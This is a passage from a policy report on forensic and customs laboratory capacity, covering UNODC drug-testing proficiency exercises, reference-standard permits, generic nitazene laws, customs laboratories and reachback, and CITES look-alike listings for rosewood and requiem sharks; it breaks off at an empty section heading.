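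The same weaknesses appear in tests of working laboratories. *Challenges in Drug Surveillance* describes an exercise in which drug-checking services, which analyse drugs for the people who use them, received 20 unlabelled substances and scored between 80% and 97.5%. Their most common errors were failing to identify a compound, presumably because their libraries were out of date, and confusing closely related compounds, such as two stimulants that differ only in the position of a chlorine atom. The exercise used substances already in circulation, so a truly unfamiliar nitazene would probably be harder to identify.

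### How the collaborative exercises work

UNODC's main test for drug laboratories is the International Collaborative Exercises (ICE), part of a quality assurance programme that UNODC has run since 1995. UNODC holds two rounds a year, and national laboratories take part free of charge. Over 400 have done so, from more than 110 countries, according to UNODC's *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Programme*.

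A laboratory can enter for seized materials, urine, or both. The samples contain internationally controlled drugs, new psychoactive substances and their metabolites. In the second round of 2025, the Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency's laboratory received four vials of unknown material on 29 October and returned its results on 29 January, according to The Manila Times' *PDEA laboratory passes intl forensic proficiency testing* (2026). It identified all eight components. A three-month deadline is far easier to meet than the OPCW's 15 days, so the exercise measures competence better than speed.

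UNODC compares each laboratory's list of substances with what the samples contained and counts false positives and false negatives. Laboratories can also measure how much of each drug is present, and UNODC then calculates a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the standard deviation that the organisers use for the comparison. A *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and any other score is questionable. If the accepted value is 860 nanograms per millilitre and *σ* is 100, a laboratory that reports 1,100 has a *z* of 2.4, which is questionable. A laboratory should look for the cause after one unsatisfactory score, or after questionable scores in two successive rounds.

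Each laboratory receives a confidential report on its performance. The public report identifies participants only by random codes, which change every round. Anonymity probably encourages weaker laboratories to enter, because a bad result won't embarrass them or give defence lawyers an argument. But it also prevents foreign courts and customs services from looking up a laboratory's record, which they can do for the OPCW's tests. A laboratory may announce its own results, as the Philippine agency did when it claimed excellent scores in every round since 2010, but laboratories with poor scores have little reason to do so.

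The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs once invited states to consider having UNODC coordinate a certification process for laboratories, which would have been closer to designation. UNODC (2010) reported on consultations with forensic experts about the idea. UNODC now presents the exercises as one step towards accreditation, which a laboratory must obtain from another body.

### Missed and wrongly reported drugs

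UNODC's *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Summary Report* (2018) covers the second round of 2017 and shows in detail how laboratories go wrong. In that round 241 laboratories from 74 countries sent in results. The seized-materials exercise had 200 participants from 68 countries, and the urine exercise had 95 from 43. The results for urine were as follows:

| Sample | Contents | Correct identification | False positives |
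|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mephedrone | 60% | 8 |
| 2 | Morphine | 88% | 10 |
| 3 | None (blank urine) | 96% | 5 |
| 4 | Ketamine and its breakdown product norketamine | 89% and 88% | 3 |

The 94 laboratories analysed four samples each, so the 26 false positives come to about seven per hundred analyses. Some laboratories reported a drug in the blank urine. A person could lose a job or a criminal case because of such an error, and careful drafting of the drug law would not prevent it.

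The result for mephedrone is the most worrying. The UN had placed this stimulant under international control in 2015, so by late 2017 it was neither new nor obscure, yet only 56 of the 94 laboratories identified it. Sixteen tested for it and missed it, and 22 didn't test for it. (The report gives 19 for this last group, but it lists 22 codes, and only 22 makes the total 94.) Of the 72 that tested for it, 78% identified it.

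Thirteen of the 16 laboratories that missed mephedrone had used GC-MS, so most of them had a suitable type of instrument. They may have lacked a reference standard, a current library or a good way of extracting the drug from urine. One of them reported methamphetamine instead, and a laboratory that hadn't tested for mephedrone reported MDMA. Both drugs are chemically related to mephedrone, so the analysts may have reported the most similar substance they knew.

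Some laboratories that had not tested for mephedrone still wrote that they had found no common drugs. One described the sample as negative for controlled drugs in both screening and confirmation. A judge reading that statement could not tell that the laboratory had never tested for the mephedrone in the sample. Listing the substances tested for in the report would avoid this problem with very little extra work.

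UNODC cautions that the results are not an overview of the quality of laboratories' work. They date from 2017, and many rounds have followed, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error laboratories make than to how often they make them today. Urine is harder to analyse than a bag of powder because it contains only traces of the drug. However, the exercise is easier than real casework in another respect, because the samples contain only substances from a menu that participants know in advance. The exercise can therefore show whether a laboratory recognises known drugs, but it provides little evidence of whether the laboratory could work out the structure of a new nitazene.

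Participation is voluntary, which probably makes the results look better than they would for all laboratories. The 2017 round included 74 countries, fewer than half of the world's total. If UNODC's figure of just over 110 countries to date is still about right, some 80 UN member states have never had a laboratory in the exercises. Some of these states are tiny and may send samples to a neighbour. But laboratories without working instruments or an available chemist are also unlikely to enter, so the results don't include their error rates.

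Because of the random codes, outsiders cannot tell whether errors are concentrated in particular regions. Other UNODC data suggest large differences in reporting. Only 20 laboratories contributed toxicology cases to the 2024 review. They were in 13 countries across the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, with none in Africa.

### Reference standards and the permits they need

A reference standard is often the cheapest item a laboratory lacks, but it is one of the hardest to replace. *Drug substitutes*, a systematic review, lists standards, samples and instruments as the main difficulties in testing for new drugs. A commercial supplier has to make and certify each standard, so it may not be available until months after the substance reaches the market.

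In Tunisia, the lack of methods and standards may have affected police drug tests. *Illicit substances identified in the urine of 11.170 suspected drug users* found that the share of positive samples fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 40.8% in 2018, although police in the region continued to seize large quantities of drugs. The researchers suspected that users had moved to new substances that the standard tests couldn't detect, but they had not confirmed this. Another possible explanation is that police had begun to test more people who hadn't taken anything.

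Even when a supplier has the right standard in stock, it may take a long time to arrive, because the standard is itself a sample of the drug. The UN conventions require an import permit from the receiving state and an export permit from the sending state for any amount of an internationally controlled narcotic, even a few milligrams. UNODC's test samples have to go through the same process, and it publishes *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Guidelines for importing test and reference samples* to help laboratories with it. A laboratory in a country that issues permits slowly may wait longest for the standards and test samples it needs to improve.

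Class-based laws can make reference standards even harder to obtain. Once a country controls the nitazenes as a family, a reference standard for a new nitazene is a controlled drug there as soon as it is made, even if the UN has not listed that nitazene. In the UK, a laboratory needs a Home Office licence for research on substances in the class. A government can prevent delays at the border by giving its forensic laboratories a general licence in advance.

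Rich regions can share the cost of reference standards. In July 2024, EUDA set up a network of forensic and toxicological laboratories, which has grown to 63 members. It later launched a kit of reference standards for the network. With a kit, laboratories don't have to choose and order dozens of standards separately. Laboratories in poorer regions would gain more from such a kit because they have smaller budgets and less contact with suppliers, but each shipment would still need permits.

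### Early warning, manuals and training

UNODC also publishes manuals on subjects such as validating a method and setting up a quality system, trains analysts and supplies field test kits. Its early warning system collects reports of new substances and shares them with other countries. By August 2026 it held reports of 1,525 substances from 155 countries and territories. Participants in the collaborative exercises can also report to it the new drugs they have seen in their ordinary work. In the 2017 round they made 185 reports of 113 substances.

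Early warning of a new drug gives a laboratory time to prepare tests for it. Forensic Magazine's *Tackling Drug Challenges through Global Forensic Collaboration*, which reprints a UNODC article, gives the example of etomidate, an anaesthetic. At an international symposium in 2024, forensic scientists heard that it had appeared on Hong Kong's drug market. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority then developed methods to detect it, and was ready when the drug turned up in vaping products there soon afterwards.

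This is a success, but Singapore is an unusually capable recipient. The same authority supplied the statistical software that UNODC used to score the 2017 exercises. A laboratory with no spare instrument time and no money for standards might have been unable to act on the same talk.

The system also depends on reports from the laboratories it is meant to help. UNODC acknowledges that regional differences in analytical capacity and reporting affect its data. When a country reports no nitazenes, there may be none on its market, or its laboratory may be unable to identify them. Laboratories in poorly covered regions that set their priorities by these reports will learn mostly about drugs that are common elsewhere.

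### Whether the assistance works

There is little independent evidence on how much UNODC's help improves laboratories. UNODC surveys the institutions it assists, and its list of *Laboratory and forensic science services* publications includes surveys for every year from 2012 to 2019 and for 2022. The 2013 survey received replies from 157 institutions in over 48 countries. Such surveys can show which services laboratories use and value, but not whether the laboratories make fewer errors. Institutions that receive free help also have reasons to speak well of it.

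The exercises provide somewhat better evidence, because UNODC can follow a laboratory from round to round. Eleven laboratories had unsatisfactory z-scores in the first round of 2017. Nine of them measured drug quantities again in the second round, and seven of the nine improved to a satisfactory score for at least one substance. Chance may explain some of this improvement, because laboratories selected for a bad result were partly unlucky and would tend to do better next time even if nothing had changed. Five laboratories had questionable or unsatisfactory scores in three consecutive rounds, so repeated feedback had not been enough to fix their problems.

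A better evaluation would compare laboratories that received a particular kind of help, such as a set of standards, with similar laboratories still waiting for it. UNODC already has the test scores needed for this comparison and could publish the results without naming any laboratory.

The future of the assistance also depends on UNODC's funding, which comes mainly from voluntary contributions. UNODC's *Annual Report 2024* describes a record year, with projects worth more than $400 million across all its work on drugs and crime. Several large donor governments then cut foreign aid in 2025, and it is unclear how much funding laboratory assistance has lost as a result. The collaborative exercises still ran in late 2025, and the early warning system was still issuing new figures in August 2026, so any cuts had not closed either service. Training visits and donated equipment may be more vulnerable,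 because UNODC can postpone them country by country without ending a programme.

### Do generic drug laws help weak laboratories?

The UK adopted its nitazene definition to stop criminals from evading the law by slightly changing a controlled molecule. The Home Office consulted universities and industry and heard of no legitimate use for the class apart from research. Nitazenes are therefore unusually well suited to class-based control, since it will catch few lawful traders by accident.

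As with the stimulant 2-MMC, a generic law can spare the laboratory some work. The British definition covers both isotonitazene and protonitazene, which differ only in whether a three-carbon group is branched, so the laboratory does not have to tell them apart to decide whether a sample is controlled. A generic law also covers new nitazenes that fit its definition before they are listed by name. The UN still lists nitazenes individually, and UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) records two additions that took effect on 29 May 2026.

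On the other hand, a generic law creates new ways for a laboratory to fail. Suppose a weak laboratory can't identify a new nitazene that no list names. If the country lists drugs one by one, the substance is still legal and the laboratory hasn't missed a controlled drug, but under a generic law the same result is a false negative. A stronger laboratory in a neighbouring country may identify the substance and support a prosecution. The generic law has thus widened the difference in enforcement between them, even though neither laboratory has changed.

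The definition also keeps changing. The Advisory Council revised its proposed wording twice before the government adopted it, each time because new nitazenes had appeared that the wording did not cover. In November 2024, two months before the definition took effect, the council identified more that it would miss. After the council reported ethylene etonitazene and its relative in October 2025, the UK government promised in its *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes* (2025) to consult on wider wording and then legislate. A large forensic service can assign someone to follow the revisions its analysts have to apply, but a laboratory with three chemists may go on using the old wording.

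Generic controls may also push suppliers towards a different family of drugs. China introduced generic controls on nitazenes in July 2025, and UNODC then saw a rise in detections of orphines. ACMD also describes suppliers exploring orphines as an alternative to fentanyls and nitazenes. By May 2026 ten countries had reported cychlorphine, an orphine, and UNODC had records of 182 seizures and 78 deaths involving it. But cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, before China acted, and some of the later rise may reflect laboratories learning to look for it. Lists of named drugs encourage substitution too, but they let a seller switch to a close relative of a listed drug, which an analyst may partly recognise. Avoiding a generic control means switching to another family, for which the laboratory's existing methods and standards may be useless.

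The UK's response to the orphines suggests a way to combine laws that name individual drugs with laws that define whole families. The Advisory Council recommended generic definitions for the orphines, but advised that a faster temporary order should cover only seven named ones, because the evidence of immediate risk was strongest for those. According to the UK government's *Circular 002/2026* (2026), that order took effect on 11 June 2026 and can last for a year. Laboratories can use the short list to decide which reference standards to buy first, and a later generic definition can cover the variants that follow.

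For a weak laboratory, whether the law lists drugs by name or by class probably matters less than having somewhere to send a powder it can't identify. A generic law lets a prosecutor act on a nitazene that isn't listed by name, but only after a laboratory, at home or abroad, has worked out its structure.

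## Customs laboratories and expert help at a distance

A customs laboratory may receive any product that crosses a border, from infant formula to industrial solvent, and often has to identify it before anyone can tell which rules apply. A drug laboratory, by contrast, usually receives items that police already suspect. The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body of customs services, helps countries set up customs laboratories. It also maintains the Harmonized System, the numbered headings that almost all countries use to classify traded goods.

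### What a customs laboratory decides

The analyst first determines what a product is made of. WCO News' *Customs laboratories* (2015) lists several products that nobody can tell apart without analysing them, including vitamin C, the drug precursor piperonal and the poison potassium cyanide.

The analyst then has to match the result to a tariff heading, which determines the duty. The heading for a ceramic mug depends on whether it is stoneware or earthenware, and the heading for a mixed fabric depends on its main fibre. The analyst therefore needs to know customs rules as well as chemistry.

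Classifying goods for duty doesn't settle whether they match a control list. One tariff heading can contain both controlled and uncontrolled chemicals, so an importer may pay the right duty on a drum of liquid that nobody has checked against the Chemical Weapons Convention. The WCO's guide to strategic trade controls, which cover goods that could help to make weapons, is meant to connect tariff codes with control lists. According to WCO News, the guide's annexes list strategic chemicals by registry number and give the tariff codes for chemicals related to chemical weapons. But registry numbers alone can't cover a whole class of chemicals.

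Most of a customs laboratory's work has little to do with weapons. Taxes and tariffs account for about two-thirds of the work in EU laboratories, according to the European Commission's *EU customs laboratories* (2025). In 2024 these laboratories analysed about 86,000 samples of drugs and 66,000 of mineral oils, but only 18,000 of chemicals. A laboratory can be excellent at this work and still have little practice identifying nerve agent precursors.

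### Why a good forensic laboratory may not help customs

In early 2024 Nigeria's customs service was still considering sites for its first laboratory, according to the WCO's *Nigeria Customs Services explores the possibility of setting up a Customs Laboratory* (2024). The country's food and drug agency already had a laboratory, which later earned a B in the OPCW's 58th test.

Such gaps arise partly because the laboratories belong to different agencies, with separate budgets and priorities. A forensic laboratory may have no spare time for customs samples, and its chemists may not know how tariff headings work. A finance ministry may fund a customs laboratory to protect fuel and alcohol revenue, but that laboratory may lack the reference standards to identify an unfamiliar precursor. A country with neither kind of laboratory has to send samples abroad or trust the shipping papers.

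Customs services don't necessarily need their own laboratories. Danish customs has used a private one since 1908. France's shared laboratory service has 340 scientists and carried out two million analyses in 2025, according to French Customs (2026). WCO experts advising Ethiopia suggested either working with an existing testing enterprise or building a customs laboratory, though building one might duplicate equipment. Sharing saves money, but customs then has to compete with other agencies for laboratory time.

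### How many customs services have a laboratory

WCO News wrote in 2015 that most customs administrations had their own laboratory, but gave no number. The best figures are for the EU, which has 79 fixed and 27 mobile customs laboratories in 25 of its 27 countries. The EU also surveys them every three years about their organisation and capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Customs Laboratories European Network (CLEN)*.

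Africa has far fewer customs laboratories. In its account of a meeting in South Korea, WCO (2024) reported that the continent had only four. The WCO didn't name them, but they may be those of Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and Sudan, whose representatives joined a similar meeting a year earlier, in person or online, according to WCO's *African heads of Customs laboratories explore best practices from Regional Customs Laboratories* (2023). The figure didn't come from a survey and may be too low. Even if the true number were three times as high, most of Africa's 54 countries would have none.

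A country doesn't have to be large or rich to have a customs laboratory. Albania has had one since 2000, and it is the only laboratory in the country with authority to analyse imports and excise goods for customs, according to Albanian Customs' *Customs Laboratory*.

### Algeria's plans

Algerian customs began planning a laboratory with the WCO in March 2020. Chemists from Belgian and Spanish customs led a four-day, EU-funded workshop in Algiers on sampling, safety and laboratory design (WCO, *Algeria takes the first step to set up a Customs laboratory*, 2020). By the second workshop, in February 2022, Algerian customs had drafted an action plan. Spanish chemists assessed the plan and visited possible sites (WCO, *Algeria steps up efforts to establish Customs laboratory*, 2022).

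That November, Algerian experts visited the customs laboratory in Amsterdam. They paid special attention to its layout because their own administration was still planning a building, according to the WCO's *Algerian experts undertake a study visit to the Dutch Customs laboratory* (2022). An Algerian delegate also took part in a WCO training programme in South Korea in 2023/24. There is no public sign that Algerian customs has opened a laboratory since then.

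Other parts of the government have moved faster. Eight mobile laboratories began testing imports at Algerian ports in November 2025, under the trade ministry's quality control centre. On 7 November 2026 the prime minister opened two fixed laboratories, one at the port of Algiers and one at the city's airport. Together they can run more than 190 analyses a day, according to The Rio Times' *Algeria Opens Army-Built Import Test Labs*. The government plans 17 border laboratories in all, according to Algérie360's *Contrôle aux frontières en Algérie*.

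These laboratories check food and consumer goods. A portable infrared instrument can test infant milk powder in 30 seconds, and other methods detect bacteria within hours. Some of the port laboratories will also check for radioactivity. The published plans do not mention tariff classification or chemical weapons precursors, so the new network may do little for the work the workshops were meant to support.

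The defence ministry built the airport laboratory in 40 days and the port laboratory in 60, according to allAfrica's *Algérie*. This suggests that construction was not the main obstacle to a customs laboratory. The president had personally ordered the import laboratories, and the customs project may never have had support at that level. Training analysts and validating methods takes much longer than putting up a building, and no results from the new laboratories are available yet.

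Algerian customs could in principle send a suspicious chemical to the gendarmerie's forensic laboratory, although the laboratory reported a false positive in the OPCW's 57th test. The two agencies would need an agreement on who takes the sample, who pays and how soon the laboratory must report its results.

### Italy and India in the OPCW's tests

Two customs laboratories entered the 57th test. The central laboratory of Italy's customs agency reported four of the seven chemicals but had enough data for only two, and OPCW gave it a D. It missed methylphosphonic acid, which forms when many nerve agents break down, as did six other laboratories, including military ones in Japan and Poland. It also missed benzilic acid, which only one other laboratory failed to report.

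In the 58th test, the Italian laboratory reported six chemicals, received credit for five and earned a C, according to the OPCW. Its gain of three was the largest among the 11 laboratories that were regular participants in both tests. Some of the improvement probably came from an easier test, and a laboratory that starts with a very low score has more room to improve.

India's Central Revenues Control Laboratory, which serves the country's customs, also entered the 57th test but did not submit its report in time and received an F*. It did not take part in the 58th. The F* does not measure how well its chemists identified the samples. They may have found all seven chemicals but struggled with the paperwork, or an instrument may have broken down. Three Indian laboratories outside customs earned an A and two B's in the 58th test, so customs officers could consult other experts.

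These results are weak evidence about customs work in general. The OPCW's tests are harder than much border work, but they don't require a tariff heading and include no fuel, food or textiles. Italy lost points for insufficient data in both tests, a weakness that could matter if an importer challenged a finding in court.

It would also be unfair to rank Italy below countries whose customs laboratories have never entered a test. Italy's was the only customs laboratory in the 58th. Customs laboratories in Italy, Spain and Belgium have also used a compact form of nuclear magnetic resonance to identify fluorinated gases in three real cases. European environmental rules restrict these gases, so identifying them is much closer to everyday border work than finding traces of a nerve agent in soil.

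### How reachback works

Reachback lets an officer consult experts elsewhere. WCO News describes how Austria's customs service does this within the country. The officer fills in an electronic form asking how to classify a product and attaches images. Laboratory staff can see the form before the sample arrives, so they know what to prepare for. They analyse the sample, and the officer later sees the result on screen.

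The laboratory identifies the product, and customs presumably takes the formal decision on duty or release. WCO News says the system saves time but gives no typical turnaround. The wait depends on how long the sample takes to arrive, how many other samples are ahead of it and whether the laboratory already has a suitable method. In most legal systems, the laboratory's report would be evidence that an importer could challenge, and it would not bind a court.

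The EU's Customs Laboratory Expert Team draws on ten member states and analyses specific samples for other members or for countries that have applied to join. The European Commission's description of the team gives no turnaround time and does not discuss the legal force of the team's findings. A court in the country that sent the sample might want proof that nobody tampered with it on the way, and might ask the foreign analyst to testify.

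Some questions need an engineer instead of a chemist, because control lists often define industrial equipment by its technical performance. Global Partnership's *Where there’s a will, there's a way* notes that the necessary details are in technical documents, not customs papers. *Strengthening inter-agency cooperation and coordination* describes how customs officers in the Philippines refer exports that may be controlled to the licensing agency for "technical reachback". The officer must get the right documents from the exporter before the agency can give a useful answer.

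Reachback can correct false alarms but cannot catch controlled items that a state fails to flag. In the invented example of States A and B, State B flagged 57 of its 1,000 consignments, but only eight of those 57 contained a member of the controlled class. Suppose it sent samples from all 57 to a distant laboratory that made no mistakes. The laboratory would clear the 49 lawful consignments and confirm the other eight. The 12 controlled consignments that State B had missed would still go through, because State B would not have sent samples from them.

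State B could also send samples from a random tenth of the 943 consignments it had passed. This would require about 94 more analyses and find, on average, 1.2 of the missing 12. Reachback therefore helps lawful traders much more than it helps catch smugglers, unless officers get better at choosing what to send.

### The WCO's regional laboratories and training

The WCO opened its first regional customs laboratory in 2014, at the central laboratory of Japan's customs service. China, India, Indonesia and South Korea now host others, and the EU's laboratory network gained the same status in December 2020. India's regional laboratory is the Central Revenues Control Laboratory, which missed the OPCW's deadline.

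These laboratories mainly train people and exchange methods. In the original programme, trainees spent a week at the WCO's headquarters and about seven weeks at the laboratory in Japan. Later trainees could go to India, Japan or South Korea, according to Freight News' *WCO Regional Customs Laboratory Professionals Programme* (2025). As with UNODC's courses for drug analysts, a trainee who returns to a country without instruments may have little chance to use the training.

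The EU's network goes further and offers to analyse samples for WCO members using sophisticated methods, according to the European Commission's *European Customs Laboratories*. A customs service in Africa could ask for help there, though the page gives no figure for how many have done so. Africa has no regional laboratory. Uganda wants to establish one and held a workshop with the WCO in April 2024 on bringing its existing laboratory up to international standards, according to the WCO's *Uganda Revenue Authority engages to improve its Customs laboratory* (2024).

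The WCO's strategic trade control programme grew out of a meeting in March 2012, at which several customs services asked for more help with controlled goods. According to WCO's *Strategic Trade Control Enforcement Programme (STCE)*, the programme trains officers to identify such goods, prepares national experts to teach others, and aims to hold two courses for trainers a year. Countries need not follow the recommendations in its guide.

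*Where There's a Way, There's a Will*, an article in the Strategic Trade Review, calls the WCO's approach "exceptionally effective". Three of its five authors worked for the WCO, so it is not an independent evaluation. Better-trained officers are likely to send laboratories more useful samples, but the programme doesn't give countries access to a laboratory.

### Delay, dependence and trade secrets

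Sending a sample away can hold up a lawful shipment for days or weeks, while the importer pays for storage and may lose a customer. Governments can shorten the wait by sending documents, images and instrument readings first, and a physical sample only if the experts need one. A slow answer may also be better than a quick one from a laboratory that can't identify the goods. Both points are weaker for ports where cargo only changes ships, because officials there often receive shipping information late or not at all, and the vessel may leave before the experts can answer.

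A country that relies on foreign experts may also lose their help when it needs it most. The experts' country may have a backlog, fall out with the country asking for help, or have companies that compete with the importer. Using several laboratories reduces this risk, and the EU spreads the work over ten countries. A customs service may also never develop its own skills if it can always ask someone else. It can counter this by asking for the spectra and the reasoning behind each answer, but only if it employs chemists who can study them.

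Companies have reason to worry about their trade secrets, since a sample can reveal a product's formula and technical documents can reveal how a machine works. For chemicals, customs can replace the company's name with a code number and choose a laboratory in a country with no competing firm. The EU already shares its tariff classification rulings in a public database that describes what goods are made of but leaves out confidential information. Specialised equipment is harder to protect, because the specifications an expert needs may be enough to identify the manufacturer.

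## Wildlife: how CITES lists whole groups because species are hard to tell apart

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets its members control a common species along with a threatened one if border officers can't tell them apart. Members can therefore account for weak identification when they write the list, whereas for chemical weapons and drugs, governments decide what to control and then look for people who can identify it.

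### The look-alike rule

CITES lists species in three appendices. Governments allow trade in Appendix I species only in exceptional circumstances. Appendix II species can cross borders with a permit, and Appendix III contains species whose trade one country has asked the others to help control. The appendices cover more than 40,900 species, about 34,310 of them plants, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025).

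Article II(2) gives two reasons for putting a species in Appendix II. Paragraph (a) covers species that unregulated trade might come to threaten with extinction. Paragraph (b), in the treaty text published by Overheid.nl, requires members to include other species if they can't otherwise bring trade in the first group under effective control. Trade in a species may therefore need a permit even if the trade does that species no harm.

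A later resolution sets out how to apply paragraph (b). CITES's *CoP17 Prop. 55* (2016), a proposal by Argentina, Brazil, Guatemala and Kenya to list the rosewood genus *Dalbergia*, quotes it. A species qualifies if, in its traded form, it looks so much like a listed species that enforcement officers "are unlikely to be able to distinguish between them". Because the test depends on officers' ability, two woods may count as look-alikes even if a good laboratory can separate them. The criterion doesn't specify which country's officers, and much of the later disagreement is about this.

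### Rosewood, one species at a time

The rosewood genus, *Dalbergia*, has 304 species by one count. Many are shrubs or vines, but some are trees with dense, richly coloured heartwood that furniture and instrument makers prize. CITES members at first listed species individually. In *CoP14 Prop. 31* (2007), Germany proposed listing *D. retusa* because of the trade in it, and *D. granadillo* only because it looks similar. By 2016 the appendices covered 61 species, and an officer with a rosewood log had to decide whether it came from one of them.

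Even specialists can't always tell rosewood species apart. The four countries' proposal cites wood scientists who found the timber of *D. granadillo* indistinguishable from that of *D. retusa*. *D. tucurensis* and *D. stevensonii* usually look alike too, but their densities differ, so an analyst who measures weight and volume accurately may be able to separate them. The standard method is to study a very thin slice of wood under a microscope, but rosewood is so hard that such slices are difficult to cut, and many of the species have the same anatomy.

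Traffickers exploited this by declaring *D. retusa* as *D. bariensis*, a similar wood that CITES did not control. Both are among the 33 species that Chinese buyers accept as *hongmu*, the wood used for luxury red-wood furniture. Sixteen of the 33 are *Dalbergia*, and CITES covered only six of those, so smugglers could declare their wood as any of the ten uncontrolled species.

Mexico made a narrower proposal, CITES's *CoP17 Prop. 54* (2016), to list 13 species from Mexico and Central America. Officers would still have had to tell similar species apart. TRAFFIC's *Solid backing for timber at CITES* (2016) reported that the members voted to list the whole genus. The listing took effect on 2 January 2017, according to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Wood and Other Tree Products*. Brazilian rosewood, *D. nigra*, stayed in Appendix I.

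The proposal relied on "domestic and international experience" to show that officers couldn't tell the woods apart, not on a trial in which officers sorted woods of known species. The anatomical evidence is stronger, because an officer is unlikely to separate two woods that a specialist with a microscope can't. However, it concerns particular pairs and doesn't show that the whole genus looks alike. The proposal also argued that many of the species needed protection themselves. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) had assessed 83 of the genus's species and classed 56 as threatened, but it had not assessed the other 221.

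### What became easier, and for whom

An officer now only has to recognise the genus. According to the proposal, this is feasible, even though traders also use the name "rosewood" for timber from other genera, such as *Guibourtia* and *Pterocarpus*. Calling a log *D. bariensis* no longer helps a smuggler, because that species needs a permit too. The listing also covers any species in the genus that botanists have yet to name, and a CITES document on the genus recommends gathering more information about them.

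In 2016 the members listed only three species of *Guibourtia* rather than the whole genus, so an officer who recognises the genus still doesn't know whether the wood is controlled.

Listing the whole genus doesn't help when nobody opens the container. Papers for rosewood leaving Guatemala described it as cardboard, scrap metal or cypress. Between 2011 and 2014 the country seized 906 cubic metres of illegal *Dalbergia* timber, almost twice the 464 cubic metres of sawn wood it reported exporting legally.

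The listing also created work for exporting countries. Before a government issues an export permit, its scientific authority must find that the trade won't harm the survival of the species. The authority therefore has to know which species loggers are cutting, while a border officer only needs to identify the genus. It also has to know roughly how many trees of that species are left. At their conference in Samarkand in late 2025, CITES members told the secretariat to focus its rosewood training on 27 priority species, so this assistance is still organized by species.

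### Musical instruments and the exemption

Guitars, clarinets and marimbas often contain rosewood. How the new rule applied to them depended on an annotation, a note that specifies which parts and products a listing covers. The first version of this annotation, #15, required permits for trade in all finished and unfinished products, including instruments. According to a CITES document, this caused significant administrative difficulties. Musicians complained in a paper for the CITES Plants Committee that they had to identify and document every *Dalbergia* part of an instrument before travelling with it.

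Pearle's *Travelling with instruments containing rosewood* (2020), a joint statement by music organisations, puts instruments at less than 3% of global *Dalbergia* consumption. The industry had an interest in a low number, but figures for African blackwood (*D. melanoxylon*), the usual wood for clarinets and oboes, also suggest a small share. According to the 2016 proposal, instrument makers needed about 255 cubic metres of it a year, while China imported more than 33,000 in 2013. The 255 cubic metres are probably partly processed wood, but even if 80% of each log is wasted, instruments would use about 1,300 cubic metres of logs a year, or 4% of what China imported.

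CITES members rewrote the rosewood annotation in 2019. Finished musical instruments, parts and accessories have needed no permit since 26 November 2019 (Wissmuller, 2019, *CITES Issues Official Notification for Dalbergia Annotation Change*). Charles Barber of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, supported the change. He called the listing essential but said that the permits for instruments had no substantive conservation benefit (*CITES Adopts Exemption for Musical Instruments from Rosewood Restrictions*, MMR Magazine). The raw wood used to make instruments remained controlled.

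This exemption works well where capacity is weak, because anyone can see whether an object is a finished guitar. According to CITES's summary of the draft of its Secretariat's *Report on the impact of CITES exemptions for Dalbergia and Guibourtia* (2025), the exemptions have little effect on the conservation of most of the species, but raw wood is hard to trace once it has been made into an exempt product. A workshop could buy illegally cut timber in its own country and export it as guitar necks without a permit.

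### What still needs a laboratory

Other parts of the annotation are much harder to apply. Pearle gives the revised text, which has separate rules for one species and for wood from Mexico and does not apply to *D. nigra*.

| What the officer has to decide | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this a finished instrument? | Its visible form |
| Is the rosewood in it *D. nigra*, which is in Appendix I? | Species |
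| Is the wood *D. cochinchinensis*, which has its own annotation? | Species |
| Did the wood originate in Mexico and leave from there? | Origin |
| Does a shipment of furniture fall under the 10 kg exemption? | Species, and the weight of each |

To apply the 10 kg limit in the last row, an officer has to tell species apart, which the genus listing was meant to make unnecessary. Under the UK's *Amendments to Notes on interpretation of Annexes A, B, C and D*, the limit applies to each species separately. A crate of finished chairs with 8 kg of one *Dalbergia* species and 8 kg of another needs no permit, while a crate with 16 kg of a single species does. An exporter can therefore avoid the permit by claiming that the chairs contain two species, and if the two woods look the same, the officer can't disprove the claim.

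To identify the species, a laboratory can compare the wood's chemistry or DNA with that of specimens from known trees. It needs a reference collection, just as a drug laboratory needs reference standards. Old heartwood often contains little usable DNA, and the owner of a valuable guitar may object to giving up a sample. A cheaper measure, which the CITES document on *Dalbergia* recommends, is to make traders state the scientific name on their documents so that an expert has a specific claim to check.

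Sometimes identifying the species isn't enough to decide whether an item is controlled. In 2025 the members banned commercial exports of wild-harvested brazilwood, the traditional material for violin bows, but kept trade in planted trees possible. Wild and planted brazilwood are the same species, so the members asked for research into near-infrared spectrometry, which measures how a material reflects or absorbs infrared light, as a quick way to tell them apart.

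### Requiem sharks

Requiem sharks are a family of 56 species that includes bull sharks and blacktips. Panama led a proposal to list all of them in Appendix II, and CITES members approved it in November 2022. Almost 70% of the species in the family are threatened, according to Dialogue Earth's *World's governments vote to transform oversight of shark fin trade*.

The proposal named 19 endangered or critically endangered species and added 35 others as look-alikes. CITES already controlled the other two species in the family. According to the proposal, fins, meat and headless, finless carcasses from the 19 closely resemble those of their relatives. The proponents compared fins from the same position on the body and found that every species in the family had at least one fin resembling that of at least one of the 19.

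An expert panel of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization disagreed. According to FAO, sharks in this family differ so much in size and shape that people can readily tell many of them apart, both at landing and in trade. The panel also warned that controlling the 35 look-alikes would cost far more than controlling the 19. Both sides may be partly right, because a whole shark has many features to identify it by, a dried fin has fewer, and a frozen fillet has almost none. The panel's objection is strongest for countries that inspect catches at the dock, and the proposal makes more sense for ports where inspectors see only fins and meat.

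In 2025 CITES members moved the oceanic whitetip, a requiem shark, to Appendix I. Officers who could previously treat all requiem shark fins alike now have to identify those of the oceanic whitetip. The white tips of its fins help, unless the fin has been skinned or processed.

### Who bears the cost of a broad list

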